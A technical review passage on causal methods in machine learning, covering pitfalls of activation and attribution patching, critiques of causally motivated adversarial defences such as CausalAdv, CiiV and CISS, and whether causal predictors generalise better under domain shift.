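A patch combines part of one run with the rest of another, and the network might never produce that combination on a real input. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proved that for almost any shape the natural activations form, patching individual coordinates will eventually produce a state outside that shape.

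In the simplest case, the natural values of two activations fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. Mixing coordinates this way always produces natural values only if the natural values fill a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

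Such a state is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But suppose a later unit becomes active only when the two activations sum to more than 1.5. Inside the circle the sum never exceeds about 1.41, so the unit is always inactive in normal use. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, so the unit becomes active. If this makes the answer the researcher expected more likely, the patch will seem to confirm a mechanism that the network never uses.

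Grant and colleagues found that three common methods of intervention produced unnatural states. As a partial remedy, they penalised departures from natural activations while fitting one of these methods to a language model with 7 billion parameters. The departures shrank, and the method predicted the model's behaviour as well as before.

Replacing a whole layer with activations from another real run also avoids unnatural states. But the later layers then repeat the other run, as in the banana experiment, so the researcher learns little about which part of the layer matters. Narrower patches are more informative but more likely to create states that the network would never reach.

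### Errors from gradient shortcuts

Patching every component separately takes one run per component, which is slow for large models. Researchers often use attribution patching instead, which estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each activation changes. If a patch changes an activation by δ, the estimated effect is the gradient times δ. This estimate is accurate only if the score changes nearly linearly as the activation changes by δ.

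For example, suppose the score is the square of an activation, and a patch raises the activation from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, and multiplying it by the change in activation, also 2, gives an estimate of 4, half the true effect.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of attribution patching's error in language models to the layers after the patched component. Earlier corrections had used the curvature of the component itself. In Zhang and Wang's tests, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's and almost uncorrelated with it. A correction based on the component's curvature alone gave errors of more than 750%.

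A proposed correction adds half the curvature of the whole network along the patch, times δ². In the example this adds ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which gives the exact answer. The ratio of this correction to the original estimate indicates how large the error is likely to be. Here the ratio is 1, so the likely error is as large as the estimate. Researchers can screen all components with the quick method and correct only those with high ratios. On a model with 8 billion parameters, applying the correction in five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82%. Even a perfect correction only reproduces the result of ordinary patching, including any effects of unnatural states.

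### Scores, input pairs and chance

The measured effect of a patch also depends on the score. In the earlier example, the logit difference was 4 in the clean run, −2 in the perturbed run and 2.5 after the patch. If only two answers are possible, the right answer has probabilities of 98.2%, 11.9% and 92.4% in these runs. The patch therefore recovers 75% of the lost logit difference but 93% of the lost probability. A researcher who only checks whether the answer is right would count it as a full recovery.

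The choice of inputs also affects what an experiment tests. Hiding a whole image with noise tests which components carry any visual information, while comparing a yellow banana with a blue one tests which components carry colour. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 short Python programs and changed one or two details in each, so that a comment or function name no longer matched the code. For example, a comment might refer to odd numbers where the code selects even ones. Both versions of each program had the same number of tokens, so every activation had an exact counterpart in the other run.

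Abdelsalam and colleagues found that misleading comments and names in code made all four language models they tested less accurate at predicting the code's output. In early layers, patching had the most effect at the altered words, and in late layers, at the end of the prompt. They caution that such results depend on the prompts, the score and the size of the patched component. They interpret patching as evidence that a component contributes to a behaviour, not as a full account of how the model works.

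Some reported effects may also be due to chance, because researchers often test many components and report the most striking results. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has 144 attention heads. If none of them mattered, a test with a 5% false positive rate would flag about seven. Researchers may also stop collecting data once the results look convincing, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow.

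Asiaee proposes replacing these intervals with confidence sequences, which stay valid however often the researcher checks the results. A simple conventional method needs 738 runs to estimate an average recovered share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, and the researcher can check the results only once. A confidence sequence that adapts to how much the results vary can need far fewer runs. For a group of 13 heads in GPT-2 Small, it took 102 runs to establish an average recovered share of at least 90%, while a simpler sequence took 1,875. Researchers who test many components can divide the permitted error rate among them.

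Asiaee also tested how much the choice of score affects the match between a network and a simplified model of it. Under mild interventions, three different scores gave statistically indistinguishable results. Under severe ones, the match was 67% by one score and 58% by another, and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

These guarantees cover only the chosen score, inputs and interventions, and do not show that these were good choices. For example, Zhang's result of 0 corrections in 50 attempts is compatible with a true correction rate of up to 7.1%. A larger sample would narrow that range, but the transplanted activations would still come from questions with the opposite answer.

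## Defence trials: does causal training make networks harder to fool?

If a causal explanation of network failure is right, engineers should be able to use it to prevent the failure. Since 2020, several groups have built training methods from causal accounts of vulnerability and attacked the resulting networks. Their results are hard to interpret without knowing how well networks perform when trained without causal methods, and how easily a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is.

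### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make a network's average loss on the training set small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that minimise the average of

max ℓ(h(x + δ; θ), y), taken over every permitted δ,

where h is the network and ℓ its loss. At each step the program first attacks the current network, typically with ten steps of projected gradient descent per image. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked images, with their correct labels. The adjustment makes old adversarial examples less effective, so the program generates new ones at every step. A popular variant, TRADES, trains the network to give an attacked image the same class probabilities as the clean one.

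Adversarial training works even when there is no spurious correlation to remove. In the earlier example, where a single number separates cats from dogs, attacks fool the network only because its boundary lies too close to the cats. Adversarial training moves the boundary further into the gap between the two classes, which stops the attacks. A rise in robust accuracy alone is therefore not evidence for a causal account of vulnerability.

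In experiments by Tang and colleagues, adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.42% to 83.94%. Accuracy under attack also tends to peak partway through adversarial training and then fall, which is called robust overfitting.

The benchmark for CIFAR-10 is the 75.28% robust accuracy of the best network in Bunzel's 2026 comparison. The causal defences are mostly older and used much smaller networks, so scoring below 75% is only weak evidence against them. It is more informative to compare the same network trained with and without the causal part.

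### Hidden gradients

A defence can also score well because the attack misses adversarial examples that still exist. Suppose an engineer adds a first layer that rounds every pixel value to one of ten levels. Tiny changes to a pixel now usually leave the output exactly the same, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. But pushing values across a rounding threshold can still change the answer, and an attacker can find these adversarial examples by leaving out the rounding when computing the gradient.

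Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied on hidden gradients of some kind. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Hidden gradients can often be detected because a one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step one, an attack without access to the network beats one with full access, or accuracy stays high when the attacker can change the image without limit.

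AutoAttack, now a standard test, runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if the network still classifies it correctly after each one. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their step sizes automatically, and a third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, alters square regions at random and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error, so it needs no gradients. The user sets only the limit on perturbation size, so there is little chance of accidentally choosing a weak attack.

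No fixed set of attacks can reliably test every defence, so researchers also need adaptive attacks, which they design with full knowledge of the defence. If a network uses random numbers at test time, the gradient from one draw may be a poor guide to the next, so the attacker should average over many draws. Croce and colleagues excluded from RobustBench any defence that used randomness or ran an optimisation at test time, because standard attacks are less reliable against such defences. Two of the best-known causal defences each use one of these techniques.

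### Deep CAMA

Zhang, Zhang and Li built deep CAMA on their graph, in which the label Y, the manipulation M and other causes Z produce the image. This generative classifier learns how labels give rise to images. Given a test image, it first estimates M. For each possible label, it then estimates Z and computes how probable the image would be given that label, M and Z. It chooses the label that makes the image most probable, after allowing for how common each label is.

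The program can also tune the model at test time. It uses perturbed test images without their labels and adjusts the parts of the model that handle M to make these images more probable. The parts that handle Y and Z stay fixed because, according to the graph, a manipulation does not change how Y and Z affect the image. Tuning clearly improved accuracy on shifted handwritten digits, and 1% of the shifted images was enough to learn a vertical shift. On adversarial examples of digits, it raised accuracy by 20 to 40 percentage points without reducing accuracy on clean images.

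Zhang, Zhang and Li tested Deep CAMA on only the aeroplanes and frogs in CIFAR-10, because generative classifiers of this type get fewer than half of the clean images right on the full task. Deep CAMA classified 88.85% of the clean images correctly, compared with 95.60% for an ordinary convolutional network, but did much better under attack. Tuning added another 5 to 8 percentage points, except against the largest perturbations, where it failed.

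These results probably overstate the gains from tuning. In the CIFAR test, the researchers generated adversarial examples against the untuned model, then measured accuracy on those same examples before and after tuning. An adaptive attacker would anticipate the tuning and choose perturbations that still worked afterwards. Zhang, Zhang and Li acknowledge that their design excludes attacks that depend on both the label and the victim model.

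It is also unclear how much of the benefit is causal. Deep CAMA did better under attack than the two non-causal models mentioned in the NeurIPS review, but Zhang, Zhang and Li attribute this to its generative structure, which earlier work had already linked to robustness. One could isolate the graph's contribution by tuning an equally large part of the same model, chosen without regard to M. If that worked equally well, the graph would have added little, much as the NeurIPS meta-reviewer suspected.

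### CausalAdv

Zhang, Gong and colleagues designed CausalAdv to make the association between label and style the same in clean and attacked images. A network first turns the image into a list of internal values. One classifier predicts the label from certain directions in those values, which stand for content. A second classifier predicts it from the remaining directions, which stand for style, with random noise added. In the main version, training minimises

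loss of content classifier on attacked images + λ × (loss of style classifier on attacked and clean images).

With λ = 0, this method is exactly standard adversarial training, and a second version reduces to TRADES in the same way. Zhang, Gong and colleagues point out both equivalences, which make it unusually easy to isolate the effect of the causal term. On a large CIFAR-10 network under AutoAttack, the causal term raised robust accuracy from 49.58% to 51.56% with standard adversarial training, and from 52.46% to 54.09% with TRADES. A competing method with no causal term scored 53.74%.

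The researchers tested CausalAdv with an adaptive attack that also targeted its causal term, and accuracy hardly changed (51.68%, compared with 51.82% under the ordinary attack). Many-step attacks worked better than one-step attacks, and attacks with full access to the network worked better than attacks without it, as expected when gradients are not hidden. CausalAdv also reduced robust overfitting. On a smaller network, accuracy under projected gradient descent fell from its peak of 51.92% to 46.38% by the end of standard adversarial training, but only from 54.44% to 51.82% with CausalAdv.

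The gain is real but may not come from the causal reasoning. According to the theory, networks are vulnerable because they rely too much on the association between label and style. Yet the extra term trains a second classifier to predict the label from style, which makes that association withstand attacks instead of removing it. A simpler explanation is that training this classifier on attacked images forces more of the network's internal values to stay informative under attack. Giving the classifier randomly chosen directions would test this.

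Another ablation supports the same conclusion. The derivation of the loss assumes a linear style classifier, but a small neural network worked better in its place. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong gradient-based method, accuracy rose from 51.00% to 51.41% with the linear classifier and to 52.51% with the small neural network.

### Instrumental variables

When a confounder is unrecorded, the adjustment formula cannot correct for it, so economists often use an instrumental variable instead. Kim, Lee and Ro (2023), in *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, illustrate this method with David Card's well-known study of education and earnings. Ability and family background affect both, so comparing graduates with other workers does not isolate the effect of education on earnings. Card's instrument was the distance from a person's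 home to a college, which affects how long people study but should not otherwise affect what they earn.

Suppose people who grew up near a college have half a year more education on average and earn 1,000 dollars more. If education is the only reason for the difference, a year of it is worth 1,000/0.5 = 2,000 dollars. The calculation needs three conditions:

- The instrument affects the suspected cause (relevance).
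- The instrument shares no common cause with the outcome (independence).
- The instrument affects the outcome only through the suspected cause (exclusion).

If colleges tend to be in cities where every job pays 400 dollars more, the exclusion condition fails. Education then accounts for only 600 of the 1,000 dollars, and a year of education is worth 1,200 dollars. Researchers can check relevance in the data, but they usually have to justify the other two conditions using knowledge of the subject.

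### Masks modelled on the retina

CiiV, Tang and colleagues' defence, uses random masks as the instrument. The masks imitate human vision, which is sharper at the centre of gaze than around it. CiiV picks one of nine points in the image and keeps most pixels near it but fewer further away. It also varies the brightness at random and averages a few of the resulting copies.

Training then adds a penalty. Suppose masks i and j leave shares αᵢ and αⱼ of the image visible, and the network's internal features are Fᵢ and Fⱼ. The penalty is the size of

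αⱼFᵢ − αᵢFⱼ.

The penalty is zero if the features grow in proportion to how much of the image is visible. Tang and colleagues assume that genuine evidence behaves this way and that spurious evidence does not. For example, suppose genuine evidence contributes 10 when the whole image is visible, and a spurious pattern contributes 2 under any mask. The total is 8 with 60% of the image visible and 5 with 30% visible. The penalty is then the absolute value of 0.3 × 8 − 0.6 × 5, which is 0.6, and it falls to zero only if the network drops the spurious contribution.

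The masks satisfy the first two conditions for an instrument, since they change the image and the program generates them independently of it. The third condition is a problem because a mask can hide a faint texture as well as an outline, so it can affect the output through spurious patterns as well as genuine ones. Tang and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the spurious patterns are local and collapse under different masks. But the penalty was derived on the opposite assumption, that the spurious contribution stays the same whatever the mask. If a misleading texture covers the whole image evenly, its contribution grows in proportion to the visible area and the penalty has no effect on it.

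The instrument also has no outcome to act on, because masking a photograph of a cat does not change its label. The instrumental calculation would divide zero by the change in the image and give an estimate of zero for the effect of images on labels. If the outcome is instead the trained network's prediction, there is no confounding to remove, because the prediction depends only on the input. CiiV is easier to understand as data augmentation with a consistency penalty, which could still be a good defence.

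Under AutoAttack with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, CiiV reached 43.23% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 43.18% for adversarial training in the same experiments. CiiV was trained without adversarial examples, and its accuracy on clean images was higher (86.89% against 83.94%). Under attack, it also did better on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes (23.05% against 20.04%), but clearly worse on mini-ImageNet, which has somewhat larger photographs (8.73% against 13.52%).

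Most of the CIFAR-100 score came from the random masking. An ordinary network scored zero, and one trained with the masks but without the penalty scored 18.32%. Adding the penalty raised the score by another 4.7 points. Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to images and averages the network's answers, scored 18.50% without an instrumental variable.

### Did the randomness protect the network or the score?

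Tang and colleagues ran many of the recommended checks. Many-step attacks beat one-step attacks, and accuracy under projected gradient descent fell to zero as the size limit grew. These checks can catch a defence that leaves no useful gradients, but one with noisy gradients can pass them, because an attacker with a large enough size limit succeeds even with poor gradients. The paper does not report how the program drew masks at test time or whether the attacks averaged their gradients over many draws.

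In one of its ablations, the AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 was 57.25% when the program used a single randomly brightened copy of each image. Averaging more copies made the input less random, and the score fell steadily, to 43.23% with three copies and 37.87% with five. Tang and colleagues attribute this to stronger distortion suppressing more of the confounding patterns. The concern is that stronger randomness also makes the attacker's gradients less reliable, which would produce the same trend.

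Repeating the attack with gradients averaged over about fifty draws would distinguish between the two explanations. If the score stayed at 57.25%, the distortion itself would be making the network more robust. If it fell to 40% or below, most of the noisier version's apparent advantage would have come from noise in the attacker's gradients. Randomness can also bias the score downwards, because each additional attack gives the network another chance to make a random mistake. The independent comparison of causal defences by Ness and colleagues, described below, did not include CiiV, so CiiV's score still rests on its designers' tests.

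### The attack as its own instrument

Kim, Lee and Ro used a different instrument, Z, which is the difference between the internal features that an adversarially trained network produces for a clean image and for its attacked version. The suspected cause is the attacked image's features. The outcome is a set of "causal features" that nobody can observe, so the method uses the correct label in their place.

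Two small auxiliary networks then train against each other. One alters the features to make correct classification as hard as possible, and the other repairs them. Finally, a new network trains with an extra penalty, called CAFE, that pulls its predictions for attacked images towards those made from the repaired features.

Kim, Lee and Ro tested all three conditions for an instrument, but two of the tests do not establish their conditions. To test exclusion, they fed Z into the rest of the network without the clean features. Accuracy was 0.0% on every dataset, and they concluded that Z alone tells the network nothing about the label. But on CIFAR-10, uninformative features should give about 10% accuracy by chance. A score of zero means that Z reliably leads the network to predict a wrong class, so Z carries information about the label.

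That is unsurprising, because the attacker used the image, the label and the network's parameters to construct the perturbation. We cannot assume that a variable with those causes is independent of whatever confounds image and label. Kim, Lee and Ro cite as evidence that adversarially trained networks are fairly accurate on attacked images, but that accuracy has no bearing on independence. Relevance does hold, but only because Z is by definition part of the attacked features.

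Kim, Lee and Ro added the penalty to five kinds of adversarial training, on three network designs and three datasets. The AutoAttack score rose in all 45 comparisons, by between 0.6 and 3.9 points, with the largest gain over standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the gain over HELP, the strongest of the five methods, was about one point. Since the repaired features come from a network trained with the correct labels, the penalty may work simply by providing better targets.

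### A guarantee for text

Unlike the image defences, Zhao and colleagues' method, CISS, comes with a proof that no permitted attack can change a given answer. It encodes a review as a list of numbers, adds random noise to the list many times, and takes the classifier's most common answer on the noisy copies.

The proof compares two distances. The first is how far the encoded review can move before the majority might change. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most likely answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the encoding can safely move by

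R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. With σ = 1, p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.05, R is about 1.64.

The second distance is how far an attacker can move the encoding by swapping words. A fixed table lists the permitted substitutes for each word, and interval arithmetic gives an upper and lower limit for every number in the encoding, whichever substitutes the attacker picks. If an encoding has two numbers that can change by at most 0.9 and 0.8, it can move at most √(0.9² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.20, which is less than 1.64, so the answer is safe. Because the program estimates the probabilities from 30,000 noisy copies, the guarantee for each review holds with 99.9% confidence.

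CISS gave correct, certified answers for 90.58% of Yelp reviews and 76.45% of IMDB film reviews, compared with 83.81% and 69.20% for the best earlier methods. Under a word-swapping attack it scored 91.72% and 78.29%, so its accuracy under the worst permitted substitutions must lie between these scores and the certified ones. An undefended language model fell to 5.68% on the IMDB reviews. The guarantee does not cover paraphrases or inserted words, but CISS still scored 74% to 83% when Zhao and colleagues combined such changes with word swaps.

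The ablations support the proof more than the causal interpretation. When Zhao and colleagues greatly reduced the weight on the training term that shrinks the attacker's distance relative to R, certified accuracy on IMDB fell from 75.25% to 48.13%. Changing the noise from σ = 0.5 to σ = 4 made almost no difference on Yelp, where the score stayed between 90.14% and 90.47%, because the encoder can rescale its outputs to match. The causal interpretation treats the noise as a confounder in the world, so an eightfold change in its spread should have affected the score.

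### How large are the gains?

The paired results on CIFAR-10 are easiest to compare in one place. All are AutoAttack scores with a limit of 8/255.

| Causal part | Added to | Network | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalAdv | Standard adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 49.58 | 51.56 |
| CausalAdv | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 52.46 | 54.09 |
| CAFE | Standard adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 45.6 | 49.5 |
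| CAFE | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| CiiV | Ordinary training | ResNet-18 | 0.0 | 43.23 |
| CiiV | Standard adversarial training | ResNet-18 | 43.18 | 54.21 |

The first and third rows use the same network design and basic method, yet standard adversarial training scored 4 points higher in one laboratory than in the other. Adding CAFE only raised the weaker version to the level of the stronger one. Ordinary details such as the training schedule can therefore matter as much as the causal terms. CiiV shows much larger gains, but it is the only defence in the table that relies on heavy randomness.

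Luo and colleagues' adaptive causal alignment (2026), which makes exceptions for classes where the background helps the network, is also a form of adversarial training. A fair control would make the same number of exceptions for randomly chosen classes, since any gain over that control would have to come from choosing the right classes.

### Four causal models under seven attacks

Ness, Marijan and Bose (2023), in *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether causal defences work for the reason their designers give. These defences try to separate the causal signal in an image, which concerns the object, from the confounder signal, which concerns everything else. If this separation makes networks robust, those that separate the signals better should lose less accuracy under attack.

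The trials covered four models trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The first was deep CAMA, without its test-time tuning, and the second was CausalAdv. The third, CaaM, uses an attention mask to pick out causal features, treats the remaining features as context, and groups training images by context to approximate the adjustment formula. The fourth, DICE, blanks out the pixels that matter most to a reference classifier and treats what is left as the confounder. All except deep CAMA used the same ResNet-18 design.

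Ness and colleagues measured separation using distance correlation. For every pair of images, they computed the distance between the two images in the causal signal and in the confounder signal, then measured how closely the two sets of distances agreed. The result is 0 if the signals are independent and 1 if they match perfectly, and the separation score is 1 minus this number. They then attacked the network with four versions of projected gradient descent, two of the Carlini–Wagner attack and a one-step attack, but did not use AutoAttack. All seven attacks had full access to the network.

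Among the 12 trained networks, those with better separation tended to lose less accuracy (r = 0.82, p = 0.001). Ness and colleagues call this strong evidence that causally separated representations help robustness, but say that four models and three simple datasets are too few for definite conclusions. The CIFAR-10 results are another reason for caution.

| | Adversarial training | Separation | Clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under attack |
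|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalAdv | Yes | 0.845 | 80.5% | 45.4% |
| DICE | Yes | 0.332 | 79.3% | 39.7% |
| Deep CAMA | No | 0.930 | 35.1% | 23.3% |
| CaaM | No | 0.064 | 83.6% | 4.5% |

The two models that used adversarial training had the highest accuracy under attack. CaaM had no adversarial training and little separation, so the lack of either could explain its collapse. Deep CAMA separated the signals best and lost only 11.8 points, but its accuracy was low to begin with. A small loss doesn't by itself show a good defence, since a network that gave the same answer to every image would lose no accuracy. When Ness and colleagues used accuracy under attack instead of accuracy lost, the correlation with separation fell to 0.43 and was no longer significant.

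The main result depends heavily on CaaM. Without its three networks, the correlation falls from 0.82 to about 0.48, which could easily arise by chance with nine networks. Even the original p-value is too low, because it counts three networks of the same design as independent evidence.

CausalAdv and DICE use roughly the same adversarial training, which makes them useful to compare. On CIFAR-100, their separation scores were 0.896 and 0.196, but they lost almost the same amount of accuracy, 28.7 and 29.8 points. On CIFAR-10, the model with better separation lost 4.5 points less. Changes within a single training run do not consistently support the hypothesis either. Late in DICE's training on CIFAR-100, separation rose while accuracy under attack fell.

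The study's correlation is open to the kind of confounding that causal defences aim to remove. The choice of method determines both how well a network separates the signals and whether it trains on adversarial examples, which has a large effect on robustness by itself. Researchers could test whether separation matters by training one network design with and without adversarial training, each with and without a penalty that forces the signals apart. They would keep everything else the same and repeat each version from several random starting points. If the penalty improved robustness among networks with the same kind of training, that would be evidence that separation helps. The closest test so far compares CausalAdv with its λ = 0 version, where the causal term contributed 2 of the 51.56 points.

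### When adversarial training strengthens a spurious correlation

The most successful defence against adversarial attacks can make a network rely more on spurious correlations. We would expect the opposite if that reliance caused adversarial vulnerability. Suppose a dataset has a genuine feature that is +0.04 or −0.04 and always matches the label, and a spurious feature that is +1 or −1 and matches it 95% of the time. An attacker who can shift either feature by 0.05 can flip the sign of the genuine feature but not the spurious one.

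Ordinary training can reach perfect accuracy only by using the genuine feature. The attacker can always reverse that feature's sign, so the network's robust accuracy is zero. Adversarial training makes the genuine feature useless, so the network has to rely on the spurious one, which the attacker cannot reverse. It is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. In a new domain where the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, the ordinary network is still always right, while the adversarially trained one is right only half the time.

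Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found this conflict in practice. In *Explicit Tradeoffs Between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, they tested 20 adversarially trained networks on five image collections, and these networks relied on backgrounds more than ordinarily trained ones did. They also showed that a spurious correlation can improve adversarial robustness as long as it holds in the test data. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* found that whether the conflict arises depends on the type of perturbation, the strength of the correlation and which feature is easier to learn.

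CaaM may illustrate the opposite case. Its designers built it to recognise objects in unusual surroundings, and researchers had reported good results on that task, but it had the lowest accuracy under attack of the four models. Ness and colleagues did not test their copies of CaaM in unusual surroundings, so it is not certain that the copies that did poorly under attack were good at that task.

These results make a single common cause unlikely. A small perturbation can reverse a feature that is small relative to the attacker's limit, but whether that feature is spurious depends on how the data arose. For example, a faint texture can be a genuine sign of disease, and a large, obvious background can be misleading. Adversarial training discourages a network from using features that are easy to reverse, but it doesn't teach the network which of the remaining features will still predict the label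 at another hospital.

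## Changes of domain: do predictors built on causes hold up better?

A tumour detector used at a new hospital stays accurate only if the patterns it relies on still correlate with tumours there. Causal theory suggests choosing such patterns in advance by predicting an outcome from its causes and ignoring whatever else correlates with it. Researchers have tested this advice mainly on tabular data about people, where the columns have names, so people can at least argue about which ones are causes.

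### The argument from invariance

Suppose a new domain changes how common certain features are, or how they arise, but not how the outcome Y depends on its causes. A predictor that has learned this dependence should still work, but one that also uses effects of Y may fail, because those effects may now arise differently.

The earlier example with X₁ → Y → X₂, where every noise term has variance 1, shows what is at stake. The best prediction of Y from both inputs is 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂, with an average squared error of 0.5. The best prediction from the cause alone is X₁, with an error of 1. If the noise in X₂ has variance v in a new domain, the error with both inputs becomes

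0.25 + 0.25v,

while the error with the cause alone stays at 1. When the standard deviation of that noise is 10, v is 100 and the error with both inputs is 25.25.

The error of any predictor that gives weight to X₂ has no upper limit, because v has none. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the general result that, among all predictors, the one that follows the true causal relation has the smallest worst-case error over all interventions on the features. This guarantee covers only the worst case. In the example, using both inputs is better whenever v is below 3, so the variance of the noise has to triple before dropping X₂ reduces the error.

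The guarantee also needs strong assumptions:

- The equation for Y, including the distribution of its noise, is the same in every domain.
- The data include every direct cause of Y, which rules out hidden confounders of Y and the features.
- The new domain differs from the old ones only through interventions on the features.
- The training data cover the values that the causes take in the new domain.

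Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, call the last of these causal support. For images, they add that identical-looking pictures must not come from causes that make different labels likely.

A predictor built on causes can lose accuracy in a new domain even if all the assumptions hold. Suppose a disease affects 10% of non-smokers and 40% of smokers in every region. The best guess for any individual is "healthy". That guess is wrong for 16% of people in a region where 20% smoke, and for 34% in a region where 80% smoke. The effect of smoking is the same in both regions, but the second has more smokers, whose outcomes are harder to predict.

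### Searching for relations that hold in every domain

Often nobody knows which features are causes. In 2019 Arjovsky and three colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which uses data from several domains to find relations that hold in all of them. The network has two parts, a representation φ that turns the input into features and a classifier w that makes a prediction from them. Training minimises the total error across the training domains while requiring that the same w be the best classifier for φ in each domain.

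Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, repeats the example from the original paper. It has the same arrows, X₁ → Y → X₂, but each domain has its own number e, which is the standard deviation of both X₁ and the noise in Y. The noise in X₂ always has variance 1. The best weights on X₁ and X₂ together are

1/(e² + 1) and e²/(e² + 1),

which are 0.5 and 0.5 when e = 1, but 0.2 and 0.8 when e = 2. The best weight on X₁ alone is 1 in every domain. IRM would therefore keep X₁ and discard X₂.

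A relation that stays the same across domains does not always give the best predictions. If an analyst fits both inputs at e = 1 and applies the result at e = 2, the error is 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 = 1.25. The invariant predictor's error there is 4, because the noise in Y has grown. It would have the lower error if X₂ became much noisier, but there is no sign of that in either domain.

Lopez-Paz, one of the four inventors of IRM, writes that there was limited evidence that it worked better than ordinary training. IRM's optimisation problem is hard to solve, so people use approximations, and a label gives very little information about which relations are invariant. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already compared many methods for new domains on image collections in 2020. Nastl and Hardt report that none systematically beat ordinary training on the pooled data.

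Vuong and colleagues attribute such poor results to the small number of training domains. The theory behind invariant prediction requires the domains together to contain every combination of genuine and spurious factors. If cows stand on grass in every country's photographs, adding more countries does not show that grass is irrelevant. They also warn that forcing a network's features to look alike across domains can remove information about the label, which makes good performance in a new domain impossible.

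### What a fully adaptable agent must know

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives a theoretical argument in the other direction, from robustness to causal knowledge. It considers an agent that observes part of its surroundings and makes a decision, such as a diagnosis. The decision earns a score that depends on the state of the world, but does not change the relevant part of that world. The agent's regret is how far its average score falls below the best possible average.

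Someone then intervenes on the world and tells the agent what has changed. The permitted changes include setting any one variable to a fixed value, shifting it by a constant, and choosing at random between several such interventions. Richens and Everitt proved that if the agent's decisions are optimal after every such change, those decisions determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that affects the score. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, its decisions determine an approximate causal model, whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. The theorem requires that some change in the world would alter the best decision. It holds for almost all decision problems of this type, and the only exceptions have finely tuned probabilities.

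The proof recovers the model by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent bets on whether Y will be 0 or 1 and earns a point if it is right. Someone tells it that X will be set to 1 with probability q, and that otherwise Y will be set to 0. The agent should bet on 1 only if

q × P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) > 0.5.

If the agent switches its bet at q = 0.625, then P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. An observer can therefore work out a causal effect from the agent's bets alone, and can reconstruct the whole model by asking enough questions of this kind.

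Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

The theorem covers agents that are robust to interventions on every relevant variable, including ones the agent never sees, so it does not imply that a network robust to a few shifts has learned a causal model. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts would reveal some causal knowledge, but a less complete model. If the same answer stays correct under every tested change, the agent never has to switch answers, and there are no switching points from which to recover causal knowledge. For example, with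 its boundary at 0.5, midway between the two classes, the one-number classifier of cats and dogs withstands any shift smaller than 0.1, but it contains no information about how pictures of animals arise.

The theorem also does not show how networks should be trained. A causal model is "learned" in this sense if an observer could reconstruct it from the agent's decisions, and it need not exist as a separate part of the network. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), concerns the ability to pursue many new goals in one environment, not the ability to cope with new environments.

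### How large the change has to be

Most real changes of domain are neither arbitrarily large nor aimed at a particular predictor. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, use a simple regression to show when the choice of features matters. In its simplest form,

y = x + s r + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is the other feature, and x, r and the noise are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The number s can change between domains.

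Training takes place at s = 1. A regression on both features learns the prediction x + r. In a new domain, its error is (s − 1)r plus noise, so its average squared error is (s − 1)² + 1. A regression on x alone leaves out the term s r, so its average squared error is s² + 1.

| s in the new domain | Error using x and r | Error using x only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
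| −1 | 5 | 2 |

The causal predictor has the lower error only when s falls below 0.5, which means the relation between r and y has lost more than half its strength. If s is always either 1 or −1, the predictor that uses both features has the lower average error as long as s is −1 in fewer than a quarter of new domains.

In the example, Machlanski and colleagues call r non-causal, but it appears in the equation for y. If that equation is read as a causal model, r is a cause of y, and changing s alters the mechanism that the invariance argument assumes is fixed. The same data can arise without this problem if a hidden variable u affects the outcome through y = x + u + noise and the recorded feature is r = s u. When s is 1 or −1, this model produces exactly the data in the table, but r has no effect on y and the mechanism of y never changes.

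### Sixteen tasks from real tables

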